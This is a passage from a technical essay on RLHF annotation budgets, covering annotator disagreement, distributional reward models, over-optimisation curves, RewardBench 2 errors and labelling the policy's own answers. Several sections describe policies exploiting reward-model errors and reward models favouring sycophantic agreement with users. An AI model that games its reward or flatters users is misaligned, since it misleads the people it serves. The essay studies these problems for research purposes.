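With one label per prompt, the team covers the largest number of contested prompts but cannot identify any of them. With five labels per prompt, it sees a close vote on most of the contested prompts it covers, but it covers only a fifth as many prompts. The last plan adds labels only when the first two annotators disagree. Most pairs agree, so it averages 2.6 labels per prompt. It covers nearly twice as many prompts as the five-label plan and finds slightly more close votes. However, two people from an evenly divided population agree half the time, so this plan drops half of the contested prompts after the first two labels.

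Under either plan with repeated labels, more than half of the 3–2 votes occur on prompts where 90% of people agree. The team would have to buy more labels to check whether each prompt with a 3–2 vote is contested.

A team needs fewer labels to learn which subjects are contested than to learn which individual prompts are. Suppose it collects two labels on each of 50 prompts about breaking bad news to patients. If opinion on these prompts is evenly split, about half of the 50 pairs of labels will conflict. If opinion is 90–10, about 18% will. Those rates are more than four standard errors apart, so 100 labels are enough to distinguish them. This works only if the prompts in a subject are similarly contested, and it doesn't identify the individual prompts that cause the disagreement.

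### Whether reward models notice

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models can predict a fairly clear winner even when annotators are strongly divided, although a model with enough labels should in principle predict a 50–50 split. They tested reward models built on Llama-3-8B on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts helpfulness scores gave an average gap of 1.57 points between the two responses when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were strongly divided, and 0.86 when most saw a tie. Models trained on every individual label, instead of the majority vote, had the same problem.

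The main test used AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that strongly divided annotators as more likely to divide people than a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. For models that give each answer a single score, Zhang and colleagues treated a small reward gap as the sign of disagreement. All of these models scored below 0.5, from 0.400 for a 70-billion-parameter model to 0.494 for one with 27 billion. A team that searched for contested prompts with these models by picking predictions near 50% would have done slightly worse than by picking at random.

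Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models that predict a spread of opinion. For each answer, their mean-and-variance model predicts an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ, which represents how much people's opinions of the answer vary. The difference between the rewards that one annotator would give to answers A and B then follows a normal distribution with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

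The correlation ρ reflects that a person who likes one answer will probably like a similar one. During training, ρ depends on how many annotators called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label matches the real share.

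Suppose the two averages are equal and ρ is zero in each of the two harmless pairs of answers to the son who asks whether to tell his father that he is dying. If both standard deviations are 0.2 for the answers that differ only in wording, the model predicts that 92% of doctors will call a tie. If both are 2 for the answers that disagree about telling the father, it predicts that only 14% will call a tie and 30% will strongly prefer each answer. A single-score model would predict a 50–50 split for both pairs.

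The mean-and-variance model reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A different model, which predicts how many annotators will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model picked the preferred answer as accurately as ordinary reward models did. An older version that ignored ties and the strength of preferences had a lower AUROC and lower accuracy, which is a good reason to record that information.

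An AUROC of 0.648 is still a weak signal. If 15% of pairs are strongly divided, and the model's scores for those pairs and for the rest follow bell curves of equal width, then about 30% of the pairs in its top tenth will be strongly divided. A search for contested prompts would then find twice as many as random selection, but people would still have to label each candidate several times.

AI judges were no better at recognising when annotators disagreed. One judge named a winner on 73.8% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

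### Noise, indifference and lasting disagreement

When the doctors split 50–50 between two answers, they may hold firm and opposite views, they may all be torn and likely to answer differently tomorrow, or they may think the answers equally good and pick one because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous either/or labels can't distinguish these cases, however many the team collects.

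Two changes to the form can help distinguish doctors who firmly disagree from those who are torn or indifferent. The first is to ask some annotators the same question twice. If doctors are evenly split between firm, opposite views, two doctors will disagree half the time, but no doctor will contradict their own earlier answer. If they are all torn or indifferent, doctors will contradict themselves as often as they contradict a colleague. The difference between the two rates therefore measures lasting disagreement. The second change is to let annotators call a tie or decline to choose, which separates the torn doctors from the indifferent ones.

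Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on artificial data. Their simulation used 512 ordinary labels per question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with the option to abstain. Diagnosing one question could therefore take about 700 labels, so the expert team could collect enough only for a whole subject at a time. A tie box, by contrast, takes almost no effort to add.

Low consistency may also mean that an annotator never had a preference and answered only because the task required an answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends excluding such labels or giving them less weight, while keeping disagreement that reflects real values. The test works only if annotators have forgotten their first answers, and it can't detect consistent mistakes. For example, a doctor who misremembers the strength of a fentanyl patch will probably give the same wrong verdict next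 month.

### Separating mistakes from real differences

One way to catch such a mistake is to ask for reasons and then have people review them. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this for natural language inference, where annotators decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without being shown who had written it. A label counted as an error if the annotator who had given it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it.

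In one item, the first statement says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for an advertising insert, and the second says that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator said that the second followed from the first, but later rejected that reasoning, as did everyone else. Another said that the two statements contradicted each other and also changed their mind, although two colleagues found the explanation reasonable. The two who had chosen neither label kept their answer because the first statement gives no upper limit.

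Annotators found errors in their own labels for 37.6% of the items. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the erroneous labels. It reached 0.69 when they instead kept only labels whose explanations most of the other annotators accepted. Some items still had more than one valid label. The error rate is probably higher than in ordinary data, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the items from a collection already known for disagreement. Some annotators may also have given up a defensible view after reading a more persuasive one, and hiding the annotators' names doesn't prevent that.

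The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item. At that rate, a team could review about 250 items in the 83 hours it would take to collect 1,000 five-minute labels. That compares well with labelling 200 prompts five times each, since the team also learns why people disagreed. But these items were only a sentence or two long, and two full medical answers would take much longer to read and explain.

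Language models can do some of this work. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, had Llama and Qwen models write the explanations and then score them. The models justified almost every possible label for every item, while people justified an average of 1.76 of the three labels per item, so the scoring step was essential. Removing the errors the models found improved later training more than removing the errors people found. Zuo and colleagues measured improvement by how well the trained model predicted the opinions of 100 crowdworkers, which isn't a good test of whether a medical judgement is right.

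Discussion can also show that annotators never really disagreed. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed their differences, corrected errors and marked answers that could both be true. Before the review, they chose identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Afterwards, their answers were the same or compatible on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective, and the annotators usually accepted that the other reading was valid.

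Some methods define disagreement in a way that excludes contested prompts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which trains a reward model to predict a range of quality levels, treats labels that contradict the recorded preference order as errors and filters them out. It counts labels as disagreement only when they preserve that order. If half the doctors prefer one answer about telling the father and half prefer the other, a filter like this could discard the view of one half.

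### More prompts or more people per prompt

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a fixed number of labels between items and raters to show most reliably that one model is better than another. Their simulator, fitted to five real datasets, generates human ratings, ratings from a model that answers just as the humans do, and ratings from a second model with some noise added. With a good division, it should be possible to detect that the second model is worse. The researchers varied the total from 100 to 50,000 labels and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500.

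On every dataset, at least one measure gave a reliable result with 1,000 labels or fewer, almost always with more than ten raters per item. The best split between items and raters depended on what the team wanted to measure. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items generally help in matching the majority vote, while more raters help in matching the full range of opinion.

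The simulation treated every rating as if it came from a new person, but real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to each. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found that accounting for this raises the number of labels teams need. On a dataset of toxic comments, the number needed for a reliable comparison by majority vote rose from 500 to 2,500. Majority vote worked best with one rater per comment on that dataset, but with 40 raters per conversation on a dataset of conversations rated for safety. Measures of the full range of opinion on those conversations needed only 1,000 labels, with up to 100 raters per conversation, and at 100 raters each those labels would cover ten conversations.

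Other results point towards fewer raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of machine translation, reports that system rankings were more stable when raters judged each document once than when they judged half as many documents twice. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, uses its labels most efficiently with panels of three. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulates people marking objects in images, and consensus improved little beyond six to eight raters. It stayed low when two groups of similar size followed different conventions, because extra raters average out random errors but don't resolve a disagreement about conventions.

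All of these studies are about evaluation. If the only aim is to train a reward model that outputs a single score, one label per pair is usually the better use of the money, for the same reason that D-optimal design favours a varied batch. Repeated labels are worthwhile when the reward model predicts the spread of opinion, or when the team wants to know what people disagree about.

The team could do some of both by labeling 800 prompts once and then getting a second opinion on 200 of them. The second opinions would take a fifth of the budget and let the team estimate the overall rate of disagreement with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

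### Choosing whom to ask

The verdict on a pair also depends on who is judging. Jha compared the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. In a test with 209 pairs, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) found that trained in-house annotators and members of the public gave the same verdict 70% of the time and opposite verdicts 4.5% of the time.

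Hiring experts therefore changes a noticeable share of the labels, though neither comparison shows that the experts were right. A team that looked only at averages would probably miss the difference, because MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models that wrote the answers in the same order. But a reward model learns from the individual labels, where the difference remains. Jha also found that three AI judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. If that holds more widely, cheap AI labels are a better substitute for crowdworkers' labels than for experts' labels.

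An algorithm can choose which annotator to ask as well as which pair to label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, then estimated how reliable each group was on each topic. Their D-optimal rule multiplies the information in a label by the square of that reliability. On a close pair, a label from an annotator with a reliability of 2 therefore provides about four times as much information as one from an annotator with a reliability of 1.

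The researchers used 5,000 labels to train a reward model, had it pick the best of two to four answers, and averaged the scores people had given the answers it picked. The average was 69.7 when the algorithm chose both the conversation and the annotator, and 68.7 when both were random. Choosing only the annotator gave 69.3, and choosing only the conversation gave 68.4, slightly worse than random. The differences are small, but they suggest that a team with a mixed pool of annotators may gain more by matching people to subjects than by looking for informative prompts.

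This approach assumes that everyone is trying to report the same underlying reward, with more or less noise. If nurses consistently favour openness and most other annotators don't, the algorithm will tend to estimate that the nurses are unreliable and ask them less often. The approach therefore works well for the fentanyl pair but badly for the question about the father. This problem couldn't show up in PRISM, because only one person rated each conversation.

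In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) pursue the opposite goal, which is to capture the range of opinion on subjective tasks with few labels. After selecting an item, their method selects annotators who will help capture that range. They judge the results by measures that give minority and majority views equal weight. Across seven tasks, the method used labels more efficiently and did especially well on those measures.

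### Matching the remedy to the cause

Zhang and colleagues read a sample of diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The last column gives the remedy that seems to fit each cause best.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | Clearer guidelines, or a setting for users |
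| Format | 20% | 32% | Clearer guidelines, or a setting for users |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Clearer guidelines |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Accept the variation |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Policy on when to ask for clarification |
| Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% | Policy decision, with raters from affected groups |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% | Policy decision, with raters from affected groups |
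| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% | Policy decision |
| Refusals over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% | Clearer guidelines |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Expert |

The figures depend heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes requests from a dataset about harmful behaviour, which probably explains why two kinds of refusal are common there and absent from HelpSteer2. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text of the answers. Three of them independently sorted 50 further pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

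Clearer guidelines work when annotators lack an instruction. If half of them reward short answers and half reward thorough ones, the team can decide which it wants and tell them. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where the item lacks the necessary information. The son's message doesn't mention whether his father has dementia, and clearer guidelines can't supply that fact. The developer has to decide whether the policy should ask about it or give advice that covers both possibilities.

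When annotators disagree on a question of value, the remedy depends on why they have a say. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three possible roles in which annotators may extend the developer's judgement to more cases, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide as representatives of a wider public. If they are extending the developer's judgement, a split means that the developer hasn't made its rule clear. If they are providing evidence, the team should weight their answers by expertise. If they have authority, the team should recruit people affected by the decision and avoid treating the minority as noise.

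In the father's case, that could mean asking patients, relatives and hospice nurses as well as doctors. More labels from the original pool would only measure that pool's opinion more precisely. The team can check whether a new group is worth adding by comparing disagreement within groups with disagreement between groups. If nurses disagree with each other as much as they disagree with surgeons, profession explains little of the split.

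Little in the table justifies paying an expert. A palliative-care doctor has no special insight into whether an answer should use bullet points, and Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts. If a team sent every diverging pair to its experts, the experts would spend much of their time on style. This is a strong objection to selecting prompts for them by disagreement alone.

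It is weaker against using disagreement as a first filter. If 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 involve an error in one of the answers, such pairs make up between 5% and 6% of each dataset. These are rough estimates from small samples, but they would mean that an expert could settle the disagreement on more than 50 of every 1,000 pairs. The team could have cheaper annotators label each pair twice and explain any disagreement, then send the experts only the disputes about facts. The explanations matter because style and substance can overlap. One annotator may like a longer answer for its detail while another rejects it because one of those details is dangerous.

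The filter fails when nobody in the first group notices the error. Annotators without medical training might all prefer the answer that mentions a second fentanyl patch because it offers a practical way to calm the father. Because their labels would agree, the filter would not send the pair to a doctor.

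## Which reward-model errors do damage

Training can make an answer like the one with the second fentanyl patch more common, even if the policy rarely gives it at the start. Training rewards high scores, so it favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. The reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where expert labels are needed.

### One bad answer in a hundred

Suppose the starting policy suggests a second patch in 1% of its answers to the son, and the reward model scores those answers above all the others because they sound practical. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. The son gets the dangerous advice if any of the n answers contains it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for 16 answers and 63% for 100.

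This reward model could still score very well on a test. If it ranks all the other answers perfectly, it orders about 98% of random pairs correctly, since it errs only when one answer suggests the patch and the other doesn't. A second reward model might rank the better half of the answers perfectly and place them all above the worse half, but order the worse half randomly. It would order only 87.5% of pairs correctly. Yet with 16 answers to choose from, it would pick the best one unless all 16 came from the worse half, which happens about once in 65,000 tries.

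Reinforcement learning also produces the same bad answers, but in a different way. It usually penalizes the model for moving away from its starting policy. With that penalty, the ideal result of training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β is the penalty's strength, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the patch answers start with a 1% share and score 1 point above the rest, and β is 0.2, their share grows to 60%.

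A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, which is how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best possible. If the starting policy gives some answer once in 10,000 tries, a wrong score for it barely affects the average error, but a policy trained hard enough could give that answer nearly every time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) lists Fluri and others (2025) among the earlier accounts of this gap between testing a reward model and optimising against it.

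More data of the same kind may not correct a reward model's errors. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model with the wrong form can only approximate human preferences, and the approximation that best fits the starting policy's answers may fit later answers badly. Even unlimited labels and training might then fail to produce the best policy.

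### The true score rises, then falls

The standard measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of people, to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, that model's own score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

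For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the starting policy's. The constant a sets how fast the score improves at first, and b sets how soon the damage overtakes the improvement. The peak comes at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

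Gao, Schulman and Hilton give two reasons why the gold score lags behind the reward model's score. The first is random noise in the reward model. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, about half of any apparent gain is real, but under simple assumptions noise alone can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second reason, which is that the reward model has to score answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

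More labels raised the peak and reduced the damage. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Collecting four times as many labels helped, but training on the same labels four times didn't. A team with 1,000 expert labels therefore probably has too few to train a reward model on those alone, but it can add them to one that already works.

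*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that DPO and related methods also over-optimise, even though they don't use a separate reward model. It also found that correcting for length doesn't fix the problem and might make it worse.

A newer result connects the number of labels with the amount of optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

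√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Optimising beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. They tested the formula's dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains, though a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest reward model.

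If the gain is proportional to this formula, doubling the team's budget from 1,000 labels to 2,000 raises the ceiling by only about 5%. But the theory assumes that nobody uses any knowledge of the answers' quality to choose the pairs, so it describes the diminishing returns of untargeted labelling. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

### Where reward models fail on RewardBench 2

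*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) breaks errors down by subject, using 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users. In five of the six categories, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones and is correct if the good one gets the highest score, so guessing would score 25%. The last column shows the results for the model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

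| Category | What the reward model must recognise | How the benchmark settles the right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | Whether an answer obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checks | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | The correct solution | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Ties | Several right answers of equal value | Manual check | 81.2 |
| Factuality | The answer without factual errors | Two AI judges must agree | 84.6 |
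| Safety | When to comply and when to refuse | Rubrics and a manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus | The answer that stays on topic | The bad answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4 |

The average was 84.1. The same model still led the leaderboard when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it in *One Bias After Another*, and about 5 points separated the top five.

Assigning experts by the scores in the table would direct them to precise instructions and mathematics, where a program or a known solution can often check the answers, and would put safety near the bottom of the list. The average weights every category equally, so halving the safety errors would raise it by less than 0.3 points, however many injuries that prevented. The safety category also tests decisions about whether to comply or refuse, so a reward model could score well on it without being able to judge whether an opioid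 dose is correct.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which gives some evidence about how to fix reward-model errors. One preference dataset helped most with focus and safety, and another helped most with factuality. Combining them gave the best average for every starting model, which favours broad coverage. In mathematics, the starting model mattered more than the labels. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

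How well benchmark scores predict results depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated at 0.87 with performance when the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 answers. For PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the benchmark could identify the worst reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different trained versions of the same base model. It also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

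*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of its time, higher accuracy on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies.

### An accurate reward model can teach poorly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give the policy little to learn from. If three answers deserve scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that gives them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 has perfect ranking accuracy. But reinforcement learning makes each answer more or less likely according to how far its score is from the average, and these scores are all within 0.01 of it.

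Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the reward variance, a measure of how widely the scores of its likely answers spread. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't really fix this, because the time depends on the spread of those scores relative to the reward model's overall scale.

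They confirmed the effect by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, all adjusted to the same scale. One was deliberately flattened to have low variance despite perfect accuracy, and it improved the policy much more slowly than models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on answers from other models. The negative correlation is partly due to including the flattened model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

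High variance can't replace accuracy. In another test, scores from the publicly available reward model with the highest variance rose the most, but the true reward didn't rise with them. Accuracy also matters more for best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores counts.

The direction of an error also matters. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that giving a bad answer the wrong score is usually harmless if the score stays below the policy's current average, since training still makes the answer less likely. An error can even help. If the policy often tells the son to "ask the nurse" and rarely gives a full and careful answer, training may settle on the brief reply because it is decent and common. Scoring the brief reply too low can move the policy to the better answer sooner.

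They also prove that errors on very rare answers have little effect over a limited period of training. The longer that period, the rarer an answer has to be for the proof to apply, and the maximum probability it can have shrinks exponentially. The proof therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the patch example. Drawing 100 answers and keeping the top one also searches for rare answers directly.

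Shang and colleagues used these ideas to build a version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each to test how well this measure predicted the language models' gains. It usually predicted them better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. A team can't yet rely on any such score to find the errors worth an expert's time.

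### Four causes and their repairs

More labels repair only some errors. The table gives the repair that the evidence best supports for each cause.

| Cause of the error | More labels | Better labels | Different model or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar prompts or answers | Yes, if they cover the gap | Where the subject needs an expert | A stronger starting model can help |
| Style shortcuts | No, if they share the bias | Pairs that differ only in style | Correct the scores directly |
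| Factual mistakes people miss | No | Experts with time to check | A program or a reference answer |
| Averaged-away disagreement | No | Record who chose what, and how strongly | Predict or serve different groups |

**Unfamiliar prompts and answers** are the strongest reason to buy labels, as the gains from combining datasets in RewardBench 2 suggest. The labels have to cover new kinds of answers as well as new subjects, because the policy may produce a kind of answer that didn't appear in the data the team collected.

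Strong reward models still rely on **style shortcuts**. Fein and colleagues tested five models, including the RewardBench 2 leader. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

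Fixing these errors rarely requires an expert. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity on long and short versions of the same correct answers, found the direction in which the two differ, and subtracted it before the model calculated its score. For general prompts, 293 examples were enough to build the correction, which improved length-adjusted results in best-of-64 sampling for four of the five reward models.

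Removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against the top reward model on RewardBench 2 and added a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. They prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a real repair from one that only shifts the bias, even if the true rewards are known. Testing the trained policy's own answers for several biases can distinguish the two, but none of the 30 published repairs they surveyed has enough reported evidence of this kind.

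A bias toward agreeing with the user is harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Subtracting a direction didn't work, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. If the son writes that he thinks a second patch would calm his father, a reward model might reward the policy for agreeing, even if it can otherwise identify the second patch as dangerous.

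More labels from the same source can repeat this bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to an AI judge's preferences and found that it rewarded flattery, although the judge's written principles discouraged it. Because the reward model scored flattery separately, the researchers could turn that reward into a penalty, and the policies became less sensitive to users' opinions. To find prompts with this problem, a team could use the method in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which compares the average scores of 64 answers that agree with the user and 64 that correct them.

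**Factual mistakes that people miss** are the strongest reason to pay for expertise, but the error analyses cover them least. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their experiments leave out errors in the labels, because the gold model is correct by definition. RewardBench 2 also can't detect a mistake that both of its AI judges miss.

Suppose 70% of ordinary annotators prefer the answer with the second patch. More of their labels will only make the reward model's estimate more precise, at a gap of about 0.85 in that answer's favour. If the team has ten such labels, split 7–3, and adds one from a doctor, the split becomes 7–4 and the majority still favours the dangerous answer. To correct this, the team has to replace the ordinary labels or give the doctor's much more weight.

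A doctor could also write down the correct advice for an AI judge to use. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that automatic verifiers were the hardest to exploit, followed by an AI judge given the correct answer. An AI judge given only a good model-written answer for comparison did worst.

**Averaged-away disagreement** can do damage even when the reward model fits its labels perfectly. If 55% of doctors would tell the father and 45% would wait, the reward gap is 0.2. If the starting policy gives each kind of advice half the time, training with a penalty strength β of 1 reproduces the 55–45 split. With β at 0.05, the policy advises telling the father 98% of the time. Collecting more labels would make the 55% estimate more precise but barely change this result. The repeated-label studies also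 found that single-score models tend to predict a clearer winner than the labels justify, which makes the policy even more one-sided.

### Labels on the policy's own answers

The errors that matter are in how the reward model scores the policy's own answers, so a natural remedy is to label those answers. Razin and colleagues tested this by training five reward models on the same prompts. For some prompts, the labelled pairs came from the policy they were about to train, and for the rest, from an existing dataset of other models' answers. A larger reward model labelled all the pairs.

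| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

The first reward model was the most accurate of the five on other models' answers but the least accurate on answers from the policy it was used to train. Reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. A mix looks safest, since using the policy's own answers for 75% of prompts captured nearly all the benefit and lowered accuracy on other answers by only 3 points. The older answers may become relevant again if training changes the policy a lot.

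This experiment collected its labels once, before training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate the benefit of collecting labels repeatedly. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k, where b is the damage constant for reinforcement learning. Moving from one round to four adds 1.39bd, and moving from four to eight adds another 0.69bd. The calculation assumes that every round's reward model is as good as the first, which is doubtful when 1,000 labels have to cover all the rounds. A few rounds, each adding to the earlier labels, seem more sensible than many small ones.

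In the direct evidence, the benefit of repeated collection is harder to separate from that of other improvements. Asghari and colleagues reported a tenfold saving, but their system used a better method of choosing pairs as well as continued labelling of fresh answers.

A team can get part of the benefit from labels it already has. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, paused training twice and each time updated the reward model on the 2,000 existing pairs most similar to the policy's current answers. After the second update, all four versions of the method beat a policy whose reward model had learned from 2,000 random pairs, with win rates of 53% to 59%. Against a policy whose reward model had learned from 75,000 random pairs, two versions won 55% of the time and the other two won 41%. These results are suggestive at best, because the policy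 was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and an AI judge picked the winners.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's answers without new human labels. It discards answers with ambiguous scores and uses the rest as good and bad examples. This may keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes, but it can't supply missing knowledge. If the reward model gives the second patch a clearly high score, the method will treat that advice as a good example.

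### What to show the experts

The top-n calculation suggests a way to find over-scored answers before users do, using few expert labels. If 1% of the policy's answers to a prompt suggest the patch, a random pair includes such an answer only 2% of the time, but the highest-scored of 100 answers suggests the patch 63% of the time. Comparing that answer with a typical one would expose the error about 30 times as often per expert label, and the extra 98 answers require only computing time. The method can't find good answers that the reward model scores too low, so some pairs should still be random.

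This is a strong argument for high-stakes prompts, provided the team knows which ones they are. Ten labels on the top-scored answers to each of ten dangerous prompts would use a tenth of the budget and catch mistakes that hardly affect average accuracy. If the first few labels on a prompt reveal no mistakes, the team can move on to another.

The case for broad coverage also gets stronger. Reward models trained policies poorly when their own training prompts differed from the ones used in reinforcement learning, and a random sample can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. But a broad sample of old answers from other models can miss the current policy's mistakes, so the team should sample prompts broadly and have the current policy generate new answers. Ordinary annotators or AI labellers can judge most of these, since style, instruction-following and much of mathematics don't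 require scarce expertise.

These analyses give little reason to buy more expert labels on contested prompts for a single-score reward model. They are weak evidence against labelling contested prompts in general, because the benchmarks mostly leave them out. Malik and colleagues deliberately made the safety category conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. Most of the other categories are built to have a right answer, so a reward model could score 100% and still push every family towards the same decision.

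The ties category comes closest, but it uses questions like "Name a color of the rainbow", where nobody minds whether the answer is red or green. A single-score model would also give equal scores when doctors are evenly divided, so the test can't distinguish indifference from conflict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences, and reports that its scores predict policy quality much better than other benchmarks do. For a question like the son's, the team can check the effect of training directly by sampling 100 answers from the policy before and after, and counting how many advise telling the father.

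## Experiments that send human labels to the AI labeller's likely mistakes

An AI labeller can judge all 100,000 of the team's prompts for less than the price of 140 expert labels. The team could therefore start with an AI label on every pair and have its experts correct the wrong ones, but it needs a way to guess which ones are wrong. Several groups have tested methods for doing this, and some report replacing more than 90% of the human labels. However, most of these methods look for mistakes only where the AI system's output shows some sign of uncertainty.

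### How RLTHF finds suspect labels

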